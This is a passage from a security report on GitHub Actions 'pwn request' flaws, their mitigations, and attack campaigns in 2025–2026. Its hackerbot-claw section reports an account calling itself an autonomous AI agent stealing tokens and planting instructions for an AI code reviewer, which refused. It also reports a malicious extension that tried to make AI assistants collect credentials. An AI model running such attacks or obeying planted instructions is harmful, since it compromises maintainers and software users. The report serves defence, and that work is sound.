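The contributor's code runs only in the first workflow, and the token that can write comments exists only in the second. A malicious contributor can still claim 100% coverage or misdirect the comment, but can't take control of the repository this way.

Splitting the workflow doesn't help when the untrusted code needs the secret. If the tests can't run without a password for a private package registry, the first workflow would need the password, and the contributor's code could steal it. The maintainer would have to find a way to test without the private packages, wait until after the merge to run the tests, or have a person read the exact code before it runs.

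Security organisations disagree about how far to trust the arrangement. SonarSource recommends it but says that the privileged workflow must not process input from the untrusted one, which, read literally, would rule out the coverage comment. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises against `workflow_run` altogether and suggests reusable workflows, which one workflow calls as part of its own run. A called workflow can't have a more powerful token than its caller. This makes it safer in one respect, but it also means the workflow can't comment on a fork's pull request, where the caller's token is read-only. Security Lab takes the most practical position of the three, accepting a pull request number or a piece of text as input provided that the second workflow treats it only as a number or text.

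### How the second workflow can fail

The most obvious mistake is to run something from the artifact. If the first workflow builds the library and the second executes the built program, the contributor's code runs on the privileged machine. A maintainer who looks only for a checkout step would miss the problem, because the second workflow doesn't check out the pull request.

Another mistake is to unpack the artifact into the working folder, where a malicious file can replace one of the job's scripts. GitHub Security Lab's later article on new vulnerability patterns recommends unpacking it into a temporary folder.

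A third mistake is inserting the artifact's contents into a command. If the second workflow reads the coverage figure and inserts it into a shell script with a `${{ }}` expression, a contributor can supply a command in place of the number. This is script injection through a file instead of a title. Checking that the value is a number prevents it.

Storing a contributor's text in an environment variable is the usual remedy for script injection, and it is safe when the maintainer chooses the variable's name. But a workflow that copies lines from an artifact into the file GitHub uses to set variables for later steps lets the contributor choose the names too. Some variables change how the shell behaves, and BoostSecurity warns that an attacker who controls this file can almost certainly run commands.

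Maintainers may also be wrong about who can start the second workflow. Security Lab found that some had set a `workflow_run` workflow to start after one that ran only on releases, and assumed that outsiders couldn't trigger either. But an outsider can open a pull request that edits the release workflow to run on `pull_request`. GitHub runs the edited workflow without secrets, and when that run finishes, it starts the privileged workflow. In the JavaScript library, a maintainer who used a second workflow to announce releases would have to assume that outsiders could trigger it.

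Checking which type of event triggered the first workflow can protect the second. Checking the repository's owner doesn't work because a `workflow_run` workflow always belongs to the base repository, so the check always passes. Security Lab found several workflows that relied on this owner check, including some in projects from Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare.

### Approval by label

Some projects keep the insecure workflow but require a maintainer to read the code first. The maintainer then adds a label such as "safe to test", and the workflow runs only if the label is present. Outsiders can't add labels themselves.

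However, the contributor can push a new commit after the maintainer adds the label but before the run fetches the code. The run then uses code that the maintainer hasn't checked, which is called a "time of check to time of use" flaw. In 2021 Security Lab recommended labels only as a temporary fix, partly because of this flaw and partly because reviewers make mistakes.

A workflow that fetches the contributor's branch by name gets whatever the branch contains at that moment, which can include commits pushed after the maintainer added the label. Using the commit identifier recorded in the event prevents this, because it always refers to the commit that was newest when the label was added. Security Lab's later article recommends the identifier, and GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, reports workflows where the code can change after the check.

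A smaller gap remains, because the contributor may push a new commit while the maintainer is reading the old one. By adding the label, the maintainer then approves code they haven't seen. OWASP describes a stricter method for workflows that start from comments. The maintainer includes the reviewed commit's identifier in the command, and the workflow fetches only that commit. This closes the gap, as long as the workflow also checks that the commenter is allowed to approve.

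Security Lab's sample workflow starts whenever someone adds any label, and checks whether the pull request has the label "safe to test". If the contributor pushes new code after the first run and a maintainer later adds the label "documentation", the workflow runs again on the new code. Removing the "safe to test" label after each run would prevent this.

Approval requirements also have to cover the trigger a workflow uses. The infrastructure company Cloud Posse required a maintainer to approve workflows from pull requests, but its documentation preview workflow used `pull_request_target`, which GitHub's approval settings don't cover. According to Cloud Posse's *Security Update*, a researcher reported the problem, and the company removed the workflow and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Cloud Posse also warns against publishing a pull request's content in a trusted place, since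 readers may believe a page because of where it appears.

### Checks on who started the run

Another common measure is to let the privileged workflow continue only if a trusted person started it. This works only if that person also controls the code. For `pull_request_target`, a workflow can require the pull request to come from a branch of the base repository, which excludes forks. It can also check that the author has the necessary permissions. Security Lab advises against a fixed list of usernames, because people lose their permissions over time and an attacker may be able to claim an abandoned name.

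The check is much weaker when a comment starts the run. If a maintainer writes "run the tests" on a contributor's pull request, the workflow confirms that the commenter is a maintainer, but the contributor can still change the code just after the comment appears. Some workflows try to detect this by comparing the times of the last commit and the comment, but the author of a commit can set its date to anything.

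Bots create a similar problem. A project that trusts Dependabot's updates may skip its checks whenever Dependabot's account triggered the run. An attacker who can get the bot to trigger a run on a pull request containing the attacker's code can then bypass those checks. TROOPERS's *Living Off The Pipeline*, a set of slides from a 2026 security conference, calls this attack a "bot-mediated confused deputy".

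### Smaller permissions

Owners can also limit what a successful attacker would gain. OWASP recommends removing all the token's permissions at the top of the workflow file and then giving each job only the permissions it needs. A labelling job, for example, doesn't need to be able to change the project's code. Owners can also tell the checkout step not to save the token to disk, which makes theft harder, although the token remains in memory.

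These measures don't protect other secrets that the job uses. Passing a secret only to the step that needs it is better than giving it to the whole job, but all the steps share a machine. If the contributor's code runs first, it can alter a program that the later step uses, and the altered program can then read the secret.

Security Lab also objected that even a run whose token had no permissions could cache a malicious file that a more privileged workflow might later restore and execute. GitHub has since made the cache read-only for `pull_request_target` runs by default, so the risk now applies mainly to workflows with that protection turned off.

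If a maintainer removes every token permission and secret, and the job runs on a GitHub-hosted runner with the cache protection in place, the contributor's code can steal almost nothing from the run. But the workflow then has no reason to use `pull_request_target`, because an ordinary `pull_request` workflow could test the same code without relying on the maintainer to get each of those settings right.

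## How common pwn requests are and what attackers have done with them

Most repositories that use `pull_request_target` are probably not open to a pwn request, because their workflows don't also fetch and run a contributor's code. In 2025, Orca Security, which sells a cloud security platform, examined 5,000 repositories that had the trigger in at least one workflow file and found that roughly 50 (1%) were exploitable. Orca doesn't say how it chose the 5,000, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

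Orca also said it would not be surprised to find many thousands of vulnerable repositories, since a GitHub search for the trigger returns over 100,000 results. At a rate of 1%, however, 100,000 results would mean about 1,000 vulnerable repositories, or fewer if some repositories appear more than once.

The cases Orca describes in detail are more convincing than its extrapolation, because it carried out the attacks and the owners fixed the flaws:

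- At Microsoft's `symphony`, a project that recommends good CI practice, Orca changed a script in a pull request and gained a token that could write to the repository. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.
- At Google's `ai-ml-recipes`, a workflow that generated documentation ran a script from the pull request. Orca gained a write-capable token and a key for Gemini, Google's AI service.
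- At Nvidia's `nvrc`, the code ran on a self-hosted runner. Orca left a program on the machine that captured the repository token during the next run. The token couldn't publish packages, because the repository's settings withheld that permission.

### Larger scans

Novee Security, which sells automated penetration testing, reported a broader scan in June 2026 for a family of workflow flaws it named Cordyceps. According to Hackread's *‘Cordyceps’ CI/CD Flaw Exposes Microsoft, Google, Apache Repos to Pipeline Hijacking*, Novee scanned roughly 30,000 high-impact open-source repositories, flagged 654 (2.2%) and verified that more than 300 (about 1%) were fully exploitable.

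Not all of these were pwn requests. SecurityWeek's *Exploitable CI/CD Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Repositories to Hijacking* also lists command injection, artifact poisoning and faulty authentication logic. For example, Novee showed that an outsider's comment on a pull request in Microsoft's Azure Sentinel repository could lead to the theft of a key that never expired.

Orca and Novee both found flaws in about 1% of the repositories they studied, but they studied different groups. Orca's figure covers repositories that use `pull_request_target`, while Novee's covers prominent repositories, whatever triggers they use, and includes more kinds of flaw. Neither figure is an estimate for GitHub as a whole. Novee warns that millions of repositories are exposed, partly because coding agents reproduce insecure workflows, but a scan of 30,000 repositories can't establish that. Both companies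 sell protection against the flaws they counted, which is a reason to rely more on their confirmed cases than on their projections.

Automated scans can also produce alarming totals that reveal little about pwn requests. *I Scanned 1,000 of GitHub's Most-Starred Repos*, a blog post by northecho-dev, reports the results of running a home-made scanner on the 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of the 777 that had workflows, 91.8% had at least one finding, but only 44 of the 24,423 findings were for `pull_request_target` combined with a checkout of the fork's code. Even if each of the 44 was in a different repository, that would be 5.7% of those with workflows. Some of the 44 may be harmless, because the scanner's rule, as the author describes it, doesn't require a step that executes the code.

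### Fixes that never reached old branches

Maintainers who correct a workflow on the default branch often leave the faulty version on the branches they keep for older releases. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, measured how often this happens. They ran zizmor, an open-source workflow scanner, on workflow files before and after each of 1.9 million commits that changed them. They counted a commit as a security fix if it removed at least one weakness and added none. They found 69,865 fixes, and in June 2026 they checked whether each had reached the project's release branches.

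Of 474,490 release branches, 224,392 (47.3%) still had a weakness that the maintainers had fixed on the default branch. Another 36.1% didn't contain the workflow file, and 74.0% of the branches that did contain it were still vulnerable. The rate was 46.5% among sampled branches that someone had updated in the previous six months, so the problem isn't limited to abandoned branches. When maintainers deliberately carried a fix over to a release branch, the median delay was 243 days.

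Most of these weaknesses have little to do with pwn requests. Two of those that survived most often were leaving the repository token saved on disk after checkout (93.6% of the relevant branches) and referring to an outside action by a tag that its owner can move to different code (91.6%). Dangerous triggers are the category closest to pwn requests. Where maintainers had removed such a trigger from the default branch and the release branch still had the workflow file, 33.0% of the release branches kept the old trigger.

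Even that figure overstates what an outsider can exploit today, because Ma and colleagues' count doesn't account for a change GitHub made in December 2025. GitHub now takes `pull_request_target` workflows from the default branch, as it already did for `workflow_run` and `issue_comment`, so an old file on another branch that uses only these triggers no longer starts a run from that branch.

The `push` and `pull_request` triggers still use workflow files from old branches, although `pull_request` runs from forks get no secrets. An old `push` workflow that refers to code by a movable tag is still dangerous, because whoever controls the tag can choose code that runs with secrets available.

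Deleting the branch may be the easiest remedy. Maintainers completed fixes for 16 of the 176 cases that Ma and colleagues reported, 14 of them by deleting the branch. Maintainers declined another 34 reports because they had no plans to maintain the branch.

### How far to trust the scanners

The backporting study depends on zizmor's accuracy, so Ma and colleagues tested it on 200 randomly chosen workflow files. Two of the researchers independently judged every finding and looked for weaknesses the scanner had missed. In this sample, 96.8% of zizmor's findings were real (its precision), and it found 99.1% of the real weaknesses (its recall).

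These high scores cover all kinds of weakness together, so a scanner could do well overall while doing badly on a rare one such as a pwn request. They also measure accuracy one file at a time. Novee argues that scanners miss the flaws it found because each workflow behaves as intended and the danger comes from how the workflows combine. This is compatible with the high scores, since a scanner may read every file correctly and still miss an attack that passes through two of them.

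Orca's cases support Novee's claim that ordinary scanners fall short, though Novee has a commercial interest in making it. In both `symphony` and Nvidia's repository, one workflow file used `pull_request_target` and called a second, reusable workflow that fetched the contributor's code. A scanner that examines each file alone would not connect the privileged trigger in the first with the unsafe checkout in the second.

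The choice of scanner matters too. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), Fares, Gamage and Baudry compared nine open-source scanners on 2,722 workflows from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. They sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten common weaknesses and found that no scanner covered all ten. They then checked 54 workflows by hand and found that scanners that looked for the same weakness differed substantially in precision and recall. They used scanner versions from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. They left out GitHub's CodeQL because they couldn't run its workflow rules locally.

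Fares and colleagues recommend combining complementary scanners. This helps catch weaknesses that one tool doesn't look for, but a maintainer would still have to trace each privileged trigger by hand through the workflows it calls or starts.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking the workflows of well-known open-source projects. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" powered by Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. The account claimed to have scanned 47,391 repositories, according to SC Media.

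Two detailed accounts come from people at security companies who examined the pull requests and run logs. They are Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, from StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI systems, and Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, from Pillar Security. Together they show that the campaign used several different flaws:

| Repository | How the attacker got in | Result |
|---|---|---|
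| `aquasecurity/trivy` | Pwn request through `pull_request_target` | Access token stolen, repository taken over |
| `avelino/awesome-go` | Pwn request through `pull_request_target` | Write-capable repository token stolen |
| `project-akri/akri` | Pwn request started by a comment | Attacker's code ran |
| `microsoft/ai-discovery-agent` | Script injection through a branch name | Execution likely but unconfirmed |
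| `DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner` | Script injection through a file name | Execution likely but unconfirmed |
| `RustPython/RustPython` | Script injection through a branch name | Shell evaluated the name, but the attacker's program didn't run |
| `ambient-code/platform` | Planted instructions for an AI code reviewer | Reviewer refused |

The attack on Akri was a pwn request as defined here, because the workflow fetched a script from the fork and ran it, though Sharma classifies it as "direct script injection". Any GitHub user could start that workflow by writing a command in a comment. According to GitHub (2026), the checkout action's newer block on fetching a fork's code doesn't apply to runs started by comments.

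Counts of the attacker's successes vary. Sharma's post gives different figures in different places (at least four, five, and at least six out of seven), apparently because it was updated as the campaign continued and because some successes were only probable. Cohen's summary covers only the attacks up to 28 February, so it leaves out RustPython. It lists three confirmed successes out of six, and all three were pwn requests.

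The attack on Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, did the most damage. Trivy's workflow checked out the pull request and then used an action stored in the repository, so the runner executed the attacker's altered copy, despite a comment in the workflow that the pull request's code was never executed. The job also held a personal access token, a stored credential that acts with the permissions of the account that created it. This token worked across Aqua's whole GitHub organisation.

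Nineteen minutes after the run, the attacker used the stolen token to push a commit directly to Trivy's default branch. They then made the repository private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension. The extension tried to use AI assistants on developers' machines to collect passwords and keys. A repository token would have limited the attacker to Trivy's repository and expired when the job ended.

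At awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, the attacker took only the repository token. Cohen did not find out whether the attacker used it before it expired.

At ambient-code, the attacker replaced a file of project instructions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read when reviewing pull requests. Claude Code recognised the new instructions as an attack and refused to follow them. It did the same when the attacker tried a subtler version. The workflow also restricted the commands Claude Code could use, so it couldn't have changed any files even if it had followed the instructions.

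### How much of it an AI agent ran

Sharma calls hackerbot-claw an autonomous bot, and a Linux Foundation advisory, posted to a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), calls the campaign an "active, automated attack". Cohen agrees that the attacks ran largely by themselves once started, but concludes that the attacker was "a human operator using an LLM [large language model] as an execution layer".

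The evidence for automation is mostly timing. The attacker pushed a commit 11 seconds after creating a fork and probed awesome-go's workflows in 59-second cycles. But someone started 10 of the 69 workflow runs in the attacker's own profile repository by hand, and this manual activity fell into two regular daily periods. Half an hour after the theft at Trivy, the attacker made the profile update itself much less often, which Cohen reads as an attempt to attract less attention.

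The timing doesn't show that an AI model was involved, since an ordinary script can push a prepared commit within seconds. Cohen counts the reworded instructions at ambient-code, which came 12 minutes after the first attempt, as a human decision, but a language model could have rewritten them just as easily. The evidence supports a heavily automated campaign in which a person made at least some of the decisions. How much an AI model contributed is uncertain, and the model's name comes only from the account's own description.

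### Nx and the problem of labels

Security reports use the term "pwn request" inconsistently. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) applies it to the August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, in which the attacker used `pull_request_target` to execute code. The article attributes the hackerbot-claw campaign to "untrusted input", although the campaign's worst damage came from a pwn request.

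"Pwn request" is used loosely, so it is safer to say only that the attack on Nx went through a privileged trigger. We can't tell from the term whether the commands were in code that the workflow fetched or in text that it inserted into a script.

Trivy was attacked more than once. Datadog attributes the malicious Trivy versions published by a group called TeamPCP to compromised credentials, and treats that attack separately from hackerbot-claw's.

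### The prt-scan campaign

Attackers can also succeed by trying many repositories, even if most attempts fail. On 2 April 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified a campaign, now called prt-scan, that targeted `pull_request_target` workflows. According to *Six Accounts, One Actor*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, one account opened over 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours. Wiz attributes six accounts to the same attacker and traces the campaign back to three weeks before anyone noticed it.

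VPN Central's *New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates* reports Wiz's count of the results, citing the news site Dark Reading. Fewer than 10% of more than 450 attempts succeeded, but the attacker compromised at least two packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The success rate doesn't show how common the flaw is, because the attacker chose the targets.

An attacker loses almost nothing when a malicious pull request fails. A `pull_request_target` workflow starts without a maintainer's approval, so the attacker can find out whether it is vulnerable just by opening the pull request.

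### AsyncAPI: a trusted release of malicious code

The July 2026 attack on AsyncAPI shows how a pwn request can reach a project's users even if the attacker never holds a publishing token. AsyncAPI makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. On 14 July an attacker opened 37 pull requests to its `generator` repository, almost all proposing a fake charity donation page. According to Wiz's *M-Red-Team*, only one of the 37 exploited a misconfigured workflow.

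That workflow used `pull_request_target` and ran the attacker's code, which stole the personal access token of `asyncapi-bot`, the project's automation account. According to AsyncAPI's post-mortem, the malicious pull request was already closed when the team discovered the flood of spam around it. Closing it did not help because the code had already run and the attacker had the token.

According to Microsoft (2026), the attacker then used the token to push commits to branches from which AsyncAPI published its packages automatically. The project's own release workflows built the malicious code and published it to npm, authenticating through OpenID Connect, which uses short-lived credentials so that projects don't have to store a publishing token. The attacker therefore needed only write access to the right branch to publish the code.

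The malicious packages also carried valid provenance signatures, which record where and how a package was built so that users can detect packages built elsewhere. The records were accurate, because AsyncAPI's own workflow had built the packages from commits in AsyncAPI's repository. Nobody on the project had authorised those commits, but provenance signatures don't record whether commits were authorised.

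The attacker published five malicious versions of four packages, which together normally had over three million downloads a week. Far fewer people may have installed a malicious version. The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded one of the packages, and it stole credentials from the machine.

AsyncAPI could have prevented the attack by merging a security fix for the workflow that, according to its post-mortem, already existed. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised Asyncapi Npm Packages* (2026) assesses that the attacker exploited a publicly disclosed flaw. Once a flaw like this is public, attackers can find it without scanning for it, so maintainers should disable the affected workflow until they have merged the fix.

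## What GitHub now blocks by default

Until 2026, GitHub's defence against pwn requests was mostly written advice. In December 2025 it had started always taking the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the default branch, but the workflow would still run if a maintainer added an unsafe line to that file. In 2026 GitHub began changing its defaults to block the most common mistakes. One change stops a privileged run from fetching a fork's code, another stops it from leaving files for later runs, and others can stop it from starting.

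### Checkout refuses a fork's code

Most pwn requests depend on the checkout action, `actions/checkout`. Version 7, which GitHub released on 18 June 2026, blocks `pull_request_target` runs from fetching a fork's pull request. The job fails at the checkout step, so the Makefile in GitHub's `make test` example is never downloaded.

GitHub lists three signs of a fork's pull request, and the action refuses if it finds any of them:

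- The step's `repository` setting points to the fork.
- The step's `ref` setting uses one of the names that GitHub gives to a pull request's newest commit and its merge commit.
- The `ref` setting resolves to the identifier of either commit.

The action makes these checks while the job is running, when the trigger is known, so it should catch even the arrangement in Microsoft's `symphony`, where the trigger and the unsafe checkout were in separate files.

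The refusal also applies to `workflow_run`, but only if the first workflow ran on a pull request event. Nothing changes for `pull_request` workflows or for pull requests from branches of the base repository, so the JavaScript library's tests work as before.

A workflow can still fetch a fork's code without the action, by calling Git directly or using GitHub's command-line tool `gh`, and then run that code. The action will also fetch code from an unrelated repository, which a stranger may control, and it doesn't block anything in runs started by `issue_comment`. GitHub has said only that it may harden other triggers later.

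Owners can turn off the refusal by adding `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true` to the step. GitHub chose a conspicuous name to make the setting easy for reviewers and scanners to detect. But its advice on when to use the setting is contradictory. In its guide to the trigger, GitHub tells owners to opt out only after confirming that nothing executes the fetched code, but in the June announcement it gives coverage reports as a reason to opt out, and producing those normally requires running the tests. A maintainer who followed that example would recreate the pwn request vulnerability.

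### Pinned versions miss the fix

A workflow keeps using the version of checkout its author specified, so releasing version 7 did not change existing workflows. GitHub planned to add the refusal to all supported older versions on 16 July, two days after the attack on AsyncAPI. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), workflows that use a floating tag such as `@v4` had received it by 30 July. GitHub moves a floating tag to each new release in that series, so the owners of these workflows didn't have to do anything. Version 1 did not get the fix.

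Workflows pinned to an exact release or a commit identifier also missed it. Pinning an action to a full commit identifier is the usual protection against someone moving a tag to malicious code, but it also blocks the fixes from GitHub that a floating tag would deliver automatically. Owners who pin must upgrade checkout themselves or accept Dependabot's proposed upgrade.

Lockfiles, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 28 October, involve the same trade-off. A lockfile records the exact commit behind each action a workflow uses, including any actions that those actions call. GitHub runs the recorded commit even if somebody later moves the tag. A project that created its lockfile after the July update keeps the refusal, but gets later fixes only when someone updates the lockfile. Dependabot makes updating easier by changing the workflow and the lockfile in the same pull request.

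### Read-only caches

A workflow that can't publish may still affect one that can, because the two may share a cache. Suppose the JavaScript library's release workflow restores its packages from the default branch's cache. An attacker who takes over a less important workflow could save an altered package there under the name that the release workflow looks up. The next release would restore that package and run it with the publishing token.

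This is called cache poisoning. It breaks the working rule because someone without the publishing token decides what the release run executes. Code review wouldn't reveal it, since the attacker hasn't changed anything in the repository.

*Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. The attackers opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained a command. A workflow inserted the branch name into a script, which gave the attackers the access they used to poison the cache. The project's release workflow then restored the poisoned files and built two releases that contained a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more themselves with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

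Limiting the repository token doesn't prevent cache poisoning. According to Houwing, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could still poison the cache and use it to attack a release workflow.

Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has given a run read-only access to the cache if people who aren't collaborators can trigger the event and the run uses the default branch's cache. This covers `pull_request_target`, `issue_comment`, and `workflow_run` after a fork's pull request. The limit is part of the cache credential GitHub issues, so an attacker who takes over the job can't remove it.

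Runs that start on a push, on a schedule or by hand can still write to the default branch's cache. An ordinary `pull_request` run can write only to its own cache, which the release workflow doesn't read.

If a restricted job tries to save files to the cache, the attempt fails with a warning and the job continues. Usually the only effect is that later runs take longer, because they have to download the files again. Owners can avoid this by saving the cache from a `push` workflow, since restricted jobs can still restore it. They can also opt out by declaring a `cache-mode` that allows writing, but GitHub warns that this brings back the original risk in a `pull_request_target` workflow.

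A read-only cache stops an attack from spreading to other workflows, but it doesn't protect the credentials in the run that the attacker already controls. At Ultralytics, it could have prevented the two releases that the project's workflow built, but not the two that the attackers uploaded with the publishing token.

### Rules outside the workflow file

In mid-2026 GitHub also introduced workflow execution protections, which are rules that administrators set for a repository, an organisation or a whole enterprise. GitHub checks them before a run begins. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes two types:

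- An *event rule* says which triggers may start workflows.
- An *actor rule* says who may start them. Administrators can choose individual users, everyone with a certain role, or apps such as Dependabot.

A workflow file can contain restrictions, such as a limit on the repository token or a condition that skips a job unless a particular person started the run. But anyone who can supply the file can remove them. The developer on the JavaScript library could do so by pushing a branch with an edited workflow.

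An event or actor rule is stored in the settings, where only an administrator can change it, so nothing a developer commits affects it. The rule also covers future workflows, whereas a restriction inside a workflow file protects only that file. If the maintainer bans `pull_request_target`, a workflow added next year with that trigger won't run.

The rules depend on who or what started a run, not on what the run does. If they let the developer start workflows by pushing, the developer can still push one that reads the publishing token. An actor rule could prevent this by excluding the developer. GitHub promotes this use, noting that owners can now give someone write access without letting them run CI. But excluding the developer would also leave their pull requests untested until someone else started the tests. For this problem, it is better to restrict the token itself with an environment.

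Actor rules also block too much when used against outsiders. On a public project, excluding everyone with only read access would stop ordinary tests, which are safe and useful, from running on pull requests from forks. Event rules suit that case better because they can ban the dangerous triggers and still allow `pull_request`. Actor rules are more useful for narrower purposes, such as letting only maintainers start workflows by hand.

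Before enforcing a rule, administrators can put it in evaluate mode, which lets every run proceed but records those the rule would have blocked. Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler, the Python Software Foundation developers whose post Slashdot quoted, recommend evaluating rules first, having applied such policies to the foundation's three GitHub organisations. They say that one policy can cover a whole organisation only on a paid Team or Enterprise plan. On the free plan, owners have to set up each repository separately, which is a lot of work for a volunteer project with dozens of them.

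### The default block on `pull_request_target`

GitHub then used an event rule to change the default for public repositories. If a public repository has no event policy, GitHub adds one that blocks `pull_request_target`. This prevents a pwn request because the privileged run never starts. An existing policy takes precedence, so a project that already allows the trigger can still use it. The change doesn't apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines.

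The policy started in evaluate mode. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) gives the original enforcement date as 2 November 2026. On that day, GitHub postponed enforcement to 2 December and announced two-hour trial windows on 9 and 16 November. During these windows, a blocked workflow would fail with an error message before running any steps. At other times, it would run with a warning. The announcement gives no reason for the delay and no estimate of how many repositories the block would affect.

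On 23 November, GitHub's documentation still listed enforcement as due on 2 December, so the effects described here are predictions. In the JavaScript library, each new pull request would show a failed run of the labelling workflow instead of a label. This would be a nuisance but do no lasting damage.

The effect would be worse for a project that uses the trigger to post a required check, because the check would never arrive and nobody could merge a pull request by the ordinary route until an administrator changed the policy. Owners would notice this during the trial windows only if their project received a pull request in those four hours. Other owners had to look at the policy's insights page, which lists the runs that the rule would have blocked.

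Owners who need the `pull_request_target` trigger can explicitly allow it, and can limit the permission to particular workflow files. For example, the library's maintainer could allow it only for the labelling workflow, and GitHub would still block any other workflow that someone later added with that trigger.

Such an exception depends on the file's name, not its contents. If a colleague later changes the labelling workflow to fetch and build the pull request, the policy will still let it run. The refusal in `actions/checkout` would then be the main protection left, and it wouldn't help if the workflow fetched the code with `gh`.

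### Held runs

The measures described so far do little against an attacker who has stolen a developer's access token. Such an attacker can push a malicious workflow file to a branch, and GitHub will run it as it would run the developer's own. To counter such attacks, according to TechRepublic, GitHub announced on 28 July 2026 that it would hold suspicious runs in public repositories until someone with write access approved them.

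The approver has to be logged in to GitHub's website, so an attacker who has only a token can push the workflow but can't approve the run. An attacker who has taken over a collaborator's browser session might be able to do both.

GitHub hasn't published the false-positive rate it expects. The rate matters because maintainers who saw many false alarms would learn to approve runs without reading them. TechRepublic suggests checking who started the run, what changed in `.github/workflows`, which permissions the run requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. A maintainer who can't tell whether the run is safe should ask someone else before approving it.

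### The argument over defaults

The best argument for strict defaults is that years of written warnings didn't stop pwn requests. GitHub Security Lab described the attack in 2021, and attackers were still using it in 2026. Larson and Fiedler write that the maintainers of the compromised projects "weren't careless", because the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by a single line. If careful people keep making the same mistake, more documentation is unlikely to prevent it.

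*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), a blog post from April, makes a similar case by comparing incidents. The same features appear again and again:

- triggers that let outsiders start runs with full secrets
- expressions that paste text into scripts
- a repository token that can write by default in repositories created before February 2023
- action versions that can change after a maintainer has chosen them
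- a cache shared between trusted and untrusted runs.

None of these is strictly a bug, since each works as GitHub designed it. The post predicted that none of them would go away. It was too pessimistic about the cache, which GitHub restricted two months later, and partly wrong about the triggers. But a workflow can still insert a stranger's text into a script.

GitHub had tightened its defaults before, but had usually spared existing projects. Houwing gives two examples. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval allowed so that existing workflows would keep working. In February 2023 it made the repository token read-only by default, but only for new repositories and organisations. Sparing existing projects avoided complaints but left them with the weaker settings. The July update to checkout and the block on `pull_request_target` go further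 because they also apply to existing repositories whose owners do nothing.

Maintainers can reasonably object to the block, because labelling or commenting on a fork's pull request still requires a privileged trigger, and most workflows that use `pull_request_target` are probably safe. If Orca's vulnerability rate of about 1% holds more widely, the block interrupts about 99 repositories that aren't vulnerable for every one it protects.

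However, blocking a safe workflow does much less harm than allowing a vulnerable one. The block disables some automation until an administrator changes a setting, whereas an attacker who exploits a vulnerable workflow may take control of the project and can harm everyone who installs its software, as in the attack on AsyncAPI.

The block is hardest on projects with no active administrator, because nobody can restore the automation. But those projects are also the least likely to notice and fix a faulty workflow. The default seems right, mainly because GitHub lets owners preserve legitimate uses by exempting a single workflow file.

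### Moving to other triggers

Some users may respond to the block by switching to another privileged trigger. The 2026 defaults protect the three main ones unequally:

| Trigger | Checkout refuses a fork's code | Read-only cache | Blocked by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request_target` | Yes | Yes | In public repositories, from 2 December |
| `workflow_run` | After a pull request event | After a fork's pull request | No |
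| `issue_comment` | No | Yes | No |

Most administrators who need `pull_request_target` will probably allow it in the settings, because that takes less work than rewriting a workflow. But a developer with write access can't change the policy, so if an automated job stops working and no administrator answers, the developer may find it easier to edit the `on:` line.

How much harm this does depends on which trigger the developer switches to. Switching to `workflow_run` can be an improvement if they split the job in two, as GitHub Security Lab recommends.

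Switching a workflow from `pull_request_target` to `issue_comment` would usually make it less safe. If a `pull_request_target` workflow builds contributors' code with secrets available, the new defaults would block it at the event policy or, if an administrator had allowed the trigger, at the checkout step. If the developer changed the workflow to run when someone comments "build this", neither protection would apply, and the build would still have access to the secrets. Larson and Fiedler warn that the comment trigger carries the same risk, and hackerbot-claw had already used it against Akri in February.

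Administrators can block this route with an event policy that also leaves out `issue_comment`. Projects that start jobs from commands typed in comments would then need an exception for those workflow files. For a simple job like labelling, the maintainer of the JavaScript library would do better to allow `pull_request_target` for that one file than to rebuild the workflow around a less protected trigger.

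## Secrets on branches inside the repository

The fork restrictions and most of the new defaults of 2026 guard against people who can't write to the repository. The developer on the JavaScript library can write to it, and so doesn't need a faulty `pull_request_target` workflow, or even a pull request, to use the publishing token:

1. The developer creates a branch and edits a workflow file on it, so that the workflow runs on `push` and passes the publishing token to a step that the developer wrote.
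2. The developer pushes the branch, and GitHub runs the edited workflow.
3. The step can now publish a package with the token or send the token to another computer.

Nobody reviews the workflow before it runs, because review starts when someone proposes a merge, and the run starts before that. Rules that protect `main` don't help either, since the developer's branch never reaches `main`. In the conference talk *Not So Secret*, Alavidze (2025) demonstrated such a theft live on a repository with branch protection.

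GitHub warns in its security guide that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. The warning is accurate for secrets stored at the repository level but too broad for secrets in a well-configured environment.

Even if the developer is honest, someone may steal their credentials. TechRepublic notes that an attack through npm in May 2026 targeted developers' GitHub tokens. GitHub (2026) holds suspicious runs until someone approves them, but this may not stop a dishonest developer, who has the write access needed to approve them.

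### Where owners can store a secret

GitHub stores secrets at three levels. The table describes a repository that belongs to an organisation.

| Level | Who can create the secret | Which runs can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Anyone with write access | Runs from any branch of the repository |
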